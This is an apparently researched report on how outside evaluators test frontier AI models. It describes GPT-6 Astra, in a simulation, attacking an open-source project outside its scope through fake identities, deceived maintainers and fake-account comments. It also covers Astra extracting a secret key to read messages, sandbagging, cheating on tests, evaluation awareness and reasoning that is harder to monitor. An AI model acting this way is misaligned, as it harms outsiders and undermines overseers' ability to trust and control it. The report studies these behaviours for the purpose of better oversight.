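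Astra's task was a difficult hacking exercise on a named part of a network. Its earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Other models simulated everything, so nobody outside could be harmed. Most runs began with a summary of the work so far, like those an agent writes for itself during a long task. The summary did not suggest attacking anyone outside the exercise.

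In 29.2% of runs, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project that the target seemed to use. To do this, it created false identities and misled the project's maintainers, and in some runs it posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, though it faced fewer scenarios. The exact percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which describes these attacks as completed, but Souly and colleagues count attempts, some of which the simulated maintainer blocked.

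#### Permission and scope

The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope but did not explicitly exclude the internet. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not on the list was out of scope, the most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These runs used the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour from Astra in early testing. Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, which suggests that much of the problem was a permissive reading of the rules. That explains the remaining four runs less well, because their instructions stated the limit explicitly.

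In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person might also take such a reply as a yes, but Astra sometimes went ahead after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. The reply is standard in software for running agents, so an unattended agent could face the same ambiguity in ordinary use.

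#### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the tests offered different kinds of shortcut. The one planted in OpenAI's test was part of the exercise's own infrastructure, while those in AISI's scenarios involved strangers on the internet. A model may learn not to interfere with the test system but still interfere with outsiders.

Astra may also have got further because it is more capable. Some runs ended before the model managed to set up a false identity, and a less capable model would fail at such steps more often even if it were just as willing. The figures for the last stage therefore reflect both willingness and capability.

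The choice of scenarios probably matters less. AISI picked ten of its 100 scenarios because they provoked Astra in particular, which makes the comparison with Sol slightly unfair. But if AISI ran every scenario five times, as it planned, leaving out those ten would lower Astra's rate only from 29% to about 27%.

OpenAI included early results from this test in the system card and released Astra anyway, relying on its cyber classifiers and on a new system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. Souly and colleagues agree that the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what they saw. But they had switched the classifiers off to study the model itself, so their test can't show how much would have got through.

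### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its simulation, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October public release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report on the simulation, linked the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

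OpenAI's own explanation, that it needed more time to meet its standards, is less specific. OpenAI also reported alignment results for GPT-6 Astra without stating what rate of misbehaviour would have blocked the release. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether GPT-6.1 behaved much worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had become more cautious after a summer of incidents. Either way, GPT-6.1 is the clearest case so far of a propensity result stopping a launch.

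### Evaluation awareness

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test much as it would in real work. Evaluation awareness weakens this assumption, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Sandbagging and cheating mainly distort measurements of ability. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, and cheating makes it look more capable.

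Testers measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a possible test unprompted, and by asking it directly to tell tests from real work. In the coding-assistant study, the Opus 4.5 snapshot raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't see its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it was unaware of being tested. Even where the reasoning is visible, counting mentions gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

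Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that a model is being tested: those in the environment and those in the task. A tester can correct clues in the environment, such as a fake-looking file. But a task unlike anything people currently ask a model to do, such as redesigning its own successor's values, may itself make the model suspicious, and better simulation can't remove that suspicion. This may matter less if the model would be equally suspicious of the same request in real work, because its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide.

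Agents can find clues in their environment that their testers have overlooked. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform and tried to hide this location from it. The agent found the institute's name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed some of the institute's research activity.

A low rate of misbehaviour can be weak evidence of alignment when a model is aware that it might be in a test, as in Apollo Research's tests of Astra. Astra falsified labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but it mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days it had for the work, the low rate of misbehaviour was not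 substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In the supply-chain simulation, Astra sometimes gave the artificial setting as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to its high attack rate, but they give good reasons for concern. Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had called real. It also cited false evidence that the setting was artificial. In one run, it claimed that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and must therefore be artificial.

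This kind of mistake has also happened in real systems. According to a note in OpenAI's card, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope in earlier security incidents. A model that does harm only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if that belief is often wrong.

Comparing two versions of AISI's test gives a little more evidence. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in the earlier, less realistic version, whose results OpenAI published at launch, and in 29% of runs in the more realistic one. If Astra had attacked mainly because it saw through the simulation, more realism should have lowered the rate. But AISI also gave the simulator more turns and improved its methods in other ways, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

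### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags could score below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards that its true ability requires. Refusals can also hide ability, but testers can correct for them. Astra scored 63.33% on one biology test, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as correct.

This correction works because a refusal is visible, but a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without its monitors noticing, and found it much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by the model.

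This finding concerns what Astra can do when told to, and is not evidence that it has underperformed on its own initiative. Some people suspect that it has. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra sandbags on safety-related tasks it dislikes. His position makes the worry worth taking seriously, but it is still only a suspicion. In practice, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is now weaker evidence than it used to be, because one way of checking it no longer works well.

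### Cheating

Cheating means getting a score by a method that the test's rules forbid or its designers did not intend. A model might find the answer file instead of solving the problem, or attack the software that marks its work. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This doesn't mean that models cheated in every run.

Cheating can greatly affect a model's score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

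For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they exclude those attempts, and 70% if they count them as successes. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so how the testers score cheating determines whether tasks as long as these ten count as within the model's reach.

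No way of scoring a cheated attempt is obviously right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly and cheated only because it was quicker. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out can also bias the result, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. The best a tester can do is publish all the figures, as METR's range allows, and read the transcripts to see what the model did.

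Testers can also make a test too easy by accident. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every completed run. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended. Using this route was not clearly against the rules.

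Cheating makes a test unreliable as a measure of ability, but it also shows how the model tends to behave. A model that attacks the marking software to get a better score may also attack other people's systems when a real task becomes difficult. In the supply-chain simulation, an extreme case, Astra attacked outsiders to solve an exercise. Testers who discard cheated runs would lose some of their best evidence about how the model behaves under pressure.

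### More realistic tests

The most direct response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise. In 2025, after Sonnet 4.5 had identified some of Anthropic's tests, the company said its scenarios had to become more realistic, according to Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. It also argued that the model would rarely refuse out of suspicion in ordinary use, and that a model that questions an outlandish request is safer than one that plays along.

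AISI's case study shows that greater realism is possible. The institute studied how a real coding assistant calls its tools and copied the pattern. It then ran real tasks from its staff's work through the simulation and asked models to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. Most did no better than chance, and the best reached 62%. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the new simulation less test-like than the original Petri 74% of the time. But the changes removed most of the clues in the environment and few of those in the tasks, so all the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

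OpenAI's deployment simulation uses past coding conversations from inside the company instead of invented tasks. OpenAI removes the final turn of each conversation and has the new model write a replacement, while another model simulates the tools. This gives a rough forecast of how the new model would behave in the same job. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. A difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

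The simulation was fairly convincing. A judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and random guessing would have given 50%. But Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

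Ordinary tasks contain fewer serious temptations than staged scenarios. Office coding rarely offers an agent a chance to attack a stranger's software project, so a model could do very well on ordinary tasks and badly in AISI's simulation, as Astra did. OpenAI also warns that its internal work differs from what its customers do. Outside evaluators would need a similar stock of real conversations to use the method themselves.

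### Reading the model's reasoning

Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and testers can search it for signs of intent. AISI learned from this reasoning that Astra had considered the scope of the exercise and sometimes attacked a target after concluding that it was out of scope. It would have been hard to distinguish this from a misunderstanding by looking at the actions alone. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions.

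The model's reasoning can also show when a good result deserves less credit. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. If a model leaves a planted flag alone because it suspects a trap, the result is weak evidence of what it would do with a real one. OpenAI treats such results much like those from a test the model has seen in training. But a second model has to judge from the text of the reasoning whether the suspicion led to the good behaviour, and the text can't prove that it did.

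Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was usually shorter than Sol's and contained less of the evidence a monitor needs. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra also relied less on written reasoning. Without any, it had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. These results suggest that Astra could evade a monitor more easily than Sol, but AISI did not test whether it does.

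They also cast some doubt on the deployment simulation. OpenAI identified misbehaviour there largely by judging the models' reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could reflect reasoning that reveals less of the misbehaviour. Tests that score actions directly, such as the one with the planted shortcut, avoid this problem, and Astra does better on those too. The improvement therefore seems at least partly real, but its size is uncertain.

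Even clear written reasoning may be a poor explanation of what the model did. When Astra miscounted the characters in the code and called its surroundings fake, it may have believed what it wrote, or it may have been making an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Souly and colleagues could not tell which. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the written reasoning.

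### Examining internal activity

Testers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In principle, these could show that a model has recognised a test or is holding back, even if it writes nothing about it. Researchers can also alter the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) described an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some settings the model then misbehaved more often. This is better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks because it shows that awareness of being tested was affecting behaviour. But the researchers had to identify the right patterns first, and suppressing them may have changed other things as well.

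The most relevant evidence on sandbagging is an exercise AISI published in December 2025, which compared ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were more promising than questioning the models from outside, but they could also fail, depending on how the first team had trained its models.

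Further training worked better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters for a capability test, since the purpose is to find out what the model can do. But the method requires permission to train the model, which few outside evaluators have.

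## What outside evaluators can and cannot verify

The access an outside evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. An evaluator can show that a model writes working attack code just by querying it, but would have to search the training data to check that the model wasn't trained on the test questions. An evaluator that isn't allowed to train the model may be unable to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming, and then has to rely on the developer or leave the question open.

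### Four relations to a claim

An evaluator can have one of four relations to a developer's claim:

- Observation: the evaluator runs its own test and sees the result, as UK AISI did when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards.
- Replication: it reruns the developer's test and compares the results.
- Review: it examines how the developer ran the test and what came out, without running anything itself. METR and SecureBio did this for gpt-oss.
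- Reliance: it accepts the developer's statement, perhaps after asking for it in writing.

Observation is usually the strongest form of verification, but the gpt-oss reviewers, for example, probably learned more from OpenAI's experiment than they would have from a weaker one of their own. Replication catches mistakes in running a test but repeats any mistake in its design. Review can catch a bad design if the developer hands over complete and genuine results. Even relying on a developer's statement has some value if the statement is specific, because a company takes a risk when it puts a falsehood in writing.

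Published reports often mix findings based on the evaluator's own measurements with findings that rely on the developer's information. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, the verdict "agree" covers both. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, and it had measured the model's abilities itself. It also agreed that the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1, but relied on unpublished information from Anthropic. METR tries to point out where unpublished evidence influenced it, but someone who read only the summary table would give both verdicts the same weight.

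Developers often mention outside evaluators only in general terms in their system cards and say little about the evaluators' methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). If a developer reports that external testing agreed with its own, the outsiders may have run their own tests or may only have read the developer's results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had only OpenAI's word for this apparent agreement.

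### What it would take to check each claim

A release usually depends on at least six claims. The two papers discuss time mainly for tests of the model itself, so the times in the last three rows are rough estimates.

| Claim | Access an outsider needs | Time | Have outsiders had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least X | Black-box access, with refusals removed for dangerous subjects | Days to a few weeks | Yes, but only a small group of evaluators before release |
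| The model cannot do Y | Helpful-only version, raw reasoning, permission to train the model, and ideally its internal activity | At least 20 business days | Partly; a few have had the helpful-only version and the reasoning, often for only a week |
| The safeguards resist a stated attacker | The launch configuration, safeguards that testers can switch off separately, classifier scores and documentation | Weeks, with another round after each repair | UK AISI and CAISI have had most of this, but seldom with a reported test of the final configuration |
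| The tested version is the launched version | A way to compare the tested model and its settings with the live product | Hours per comparison, repeated after launch | Rarely |
| The model did not see the test in training | Searchable training data, or a new test that the developer has never handled | Days to search; weeks or months to write a new test | Almost never for the data; yes for new tests |
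| Misuse monitoring works in production | Live records, past incidents, staff interviews, and permission to attack through ordinary accounts | Months | Almost never |

It takes longer to check that a model cannot do something than that it can, because the tester has to rule out other explanations for a failure, such as weak prompts or sandbagging. Evaluators often lack the time to do this. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones in three weeks or less. An outside report that found no dangerous ability after a week is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

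Evaluators can partly make up for not having access to the training data by writing new questions and keeping them private. But the questions pass through the developer's systems during testing, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often won't commit to keeping them out of training. A private test may therefore be fully trustworthy only the first time it is used.

Misuse monitoring is hard to test because the usual concessions to red teams, such as switching off account bans, would invalidate the result. Someone testing whether the company would notice a criminal should have an ordinary account and no special treatment, but would then be breaking the terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal and contractual protections for good-faith testing. A test of the model alone would also miss a tactic they note, in which an attacker splits harmful work into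 harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

The closest thing to such a test so far was of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking that system. They found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody has published a comparable outside test of how well OpenAI or Anthropic catches customers who misuse its products.

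### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators' access in terms of access to the model, information about it, and time. They place grey-box access, in which the evaluator can see or change some of the model's workings, between black-box and white-box access. They combine the three dimensions into three levels, each including the one before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
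|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, and classifiers that the tester can switch off | Standing instructions to the model, a broad description of the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, and the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Training on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind each output, and classifier responses | Tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
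| AL3 | Full access to internal activity and to the classifiers themselves | Composition of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

The middle grade makes it easier to measure the probability of a rare answer. Suppose a model would give one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probability of each successive piece of text can multiply those probabilities and get the 1-in-10,000 figure from a single pass. This works only for an answer the tester already has in mind, so it doesn't replace a search for unexpected ones.

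The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but accept that others may read the code differently.

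The researchers judged that practice was uneven in January 2026. Black-box access was the norm, and many evaluations lasted only days, too short to meet even AL1's time requirement. Developers had occasionally provided parts of what AL2 requires. For example, OpenAI let outsiders train its models on their own data in 2023, and UK AISI and CAISI received classifier scores in 2025. The researchers thought AL2 was "clearly within reach", but that AL3 was beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

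Charnock and colleagues wrote that no developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. That may be right for tests of dangerous abilities, but safeguard testing has lasted longer. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, well before the summer releases, and the private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had about five weeks. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, so they may also have missed some private arrangements.

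### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator could have complete access to one model and still know little about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues therefore use a scale called AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit gives about the company as a whole.

| Level | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Readiness in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
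| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, with black-box access and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews, and reruns of some of the company's tests | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
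| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several teams, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |

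The main division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find errors and carelessness but assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. They try to detect deception only at AAL-3 and above. The cost estimates are rough guesses, as the researchers acknowledge.

Some researchers want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might correctly find that the public product is well protected, even though employees use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions. Or a company might have excellent protections on its public service but store the model's weights so carelessly that a thief could take them and run the model without any of those protections.

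Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice of the time at AAL-1. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level, though several METR employees co-wrote the paper. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Outsiders have since gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. This access to internal documents and staff resembles AAL-2. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic still withholds details of its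 models' architecture, so the arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which gives evaluators the authority to examine anything.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and published unusually detailed accounts of what it saw. Three of these reviews, from October 2025 to May 2026, show how observation, review and reliance combine in practice.

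#### Opus 4 and 4.1

The 2025 report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, sample data from the alignment tests, and the internal evidence for placing Opus 4 below an autonomy threshold. This access let METR confirm, as the public could not, that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately, that the redactions were fairly small, and that the stated reasons for them were, on balance, good.

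METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR's verdict would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR could see the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers. One interview is a useful check, but a very limited one for such a long list of assumptions.

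The checklist did lead to a correction. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out signs of bad intent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have struggled to discover this by testing the model. But Anthropic found the evidence itself, and METR's question helped only because the company investigated honestly.

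METR had to take some of Anthropic's other claims on trust. One was an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. Anthropic explained some of its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also had only Anthropic's word that the company had received no whistleblower reports of failures to follow its safety policy on sabotage.

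#### Opus 4.6

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers settled METR's objections, but readers can't see how. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection.

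The correspondence revealed methodological problems in one test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. The published score probably overstated that ability, but the problems still made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. While measuring time horizons, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the two sets of measurements weren't strictly comparable.

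METR agreed that the overall risk was very low. It remained uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but evaluators cannot have such evidence before a model is released.

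#### A survey of 16 employees

The third review examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

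Five survey participants at first gave answers that suggested the model met the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed it did. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant error because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not fully judge whether those conversations had pressured participants to change their answers.

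Even 16 clear answers would have been weak evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%". Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own test results and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably assume, wrongly, that it had accepted Anthropic's argument.

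### Proving which model was tested

An evaluator normally has to trust that it is testing the model the developer named. It may be testing a different one even if the developer is not being dishonest. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during an evaluation, or switched to compressed or weaker versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling the testers. The configuration problem that kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards also shows that a test version can easily differ from the intended one.

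The simplest check is a statistical fingerprint. The evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts to the model many times and records how often each answer appears. After the launch, it sends the same prompts to the public product and compares the frequencies. Suppose the tested model gave a certain word 30% of the time and the public one gives it 40% of the time. With 100 tries on each, the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 tries on each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

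A fingerprint can reveal a change in the model, but it can't show whether the change matters for safety. A match shows only that the models behave alike on the prompts used, and a dishonest developer could recognise those prompts and send them to the old model. A fingerprint made from harmless questions would also probably miss a change in the classifiers, which are part of the launch configuration but may act only on dangerous questions.

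Brundage and colleagues describe one tool of this kind, stampr-AI, as an early-stage effort. They include statistical signatures in AAL-2, which means they expected auditors to be able to use these signatures by about mid-2026.

Stronger methods use hardware or cryptography. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the model into the enclave, the evaluator loads the test, and neither sees what the other supplied. The chip can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, called an attestation. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system, built with software from the non-profit OpenMined on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

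Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves still need everyone involved to be online at the same time. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a computation without revealing its data. They expect such tools must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on very large computations.

Even a perfect enclave would prove only which model the evaluator tested. Showing that customers receive the same model would require similar records from the computers that serve the public. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation on this scale for AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. Until such attestation exists, they recommend that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change, so that readers know when to stop assuming the public model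 is the one tested.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' most serious reason for limiting access is security. An evaluator that studies the safeguards closely will learn how to defeat them, and its notes would be valuable to an attacker. A malicious employee of the evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. Deep access can also expose the model itself. Researchers have shown that output probabilities can reveal details such as the model's size, and that more extensive access might allow someone to reconstruct parts of it.

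Trade secrets are also a concern. Details of training and computing would help competitors, and an evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. The company's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. In its first review, METR, which had read the redacted passages, agreed that publishing them could plausibly help Anthropic's competitors.

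But a good reason to keep information from the public isn't automatically a good reason to keep it from an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk:

- Evaluators can analyse a model's internal activity through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- Their accounts can expire automatically, show them only what their task requires, and record everything they do.
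- They can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices, under non-disclosure agreements.

Brundage and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, where such a team sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions that could benefit from it. They would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

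Other industries have used these proposals for years, so they could plausibly work for AI, but they are mostly untested for the deepest access. A leaked frontier model could be copied indefinitely, which could do more damage than an accountant leaking a company's figures. This risk justifies great caution about white-box access. It is a much weaker reason to give an evaluator one week instead of four, because extra time on the same controlled connection exposes few additional secrets.

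However, the developer's staff have to spend time setting up the access, answering questions and supervising the work, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having one staff member coordinate each evaluation. The auditors' fees are probably a smaller obstacle, since even an AAL-2 audit would cost very little compared with the billions the largest developers spend on computing.

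A longer evaluation also has to start earlier, which makes it more likely that outsiders test a checkpoint instead of the final model. Evaluators could do the slow work on the checkpoint, then repeat the most important tests on the launch configuration. The second round could be short, but the developer would have to finish the product a few days before releasing it.

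## Who controls access, publication and the release decision

An outside evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask separately who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who may publish the results, and who decides on the release.

A developer that chooses its evaluators can avoid the strict ones, and one that pays them can hire someone else next time. Control over scope is less conspicuous, because a developer can keep an evaluator away from a weak point without suppressing any findings. Control over publication matters only after the evaluator has found something. The developer makes the release decision in every arrangement described below, so the arrangements differ in who controls selection, payment, scope and publication.

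### OpenAI's contract terms of November 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and approves them. Under one excerpt, testers may use their findings for non-commercial research, academic or educational purposes if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the use in writing.

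One excerpt from OpenAI's contracts with testers defines confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the tester produced with them. "Unreleased" covers particular versions and snapshots. Outsiders often test a checkpoint that the public never receives, so their results may remain confidential even after the finished model is on sale. The contract's terms are confidential too, so a tester that found them too restrictive would need permission to explain why. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

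OpenAI points to several reports that outsiders published after OpenAI had reviewed them, including METR's on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, of METR, says METR removed details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He says none of these removals affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also considers such a review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

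That seems fair for GPT-5, but the published excerpt of the contract requires OpenAI's approval without limiting the reasons for which OpenAI may refuse it. Even if the company has used this power only to protect secrets and correct errors, it did so by choice, and testers could not have relied on the contract to let them publish an embarrassing finding.

OpenAI also chose the testers under these terms and decided how much access each one needed. By default, it gave them models intended for the public or ready for use in products, and it provided helpful-only models or internal information when it considered them necessary. Testers could decline payment, but they could not fully avoid the other four kinds of control.

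### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credit for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most obvious kind of pressure, but no rule about a single payment can remove an assessor's reason not to annoy a client that might hire it again.

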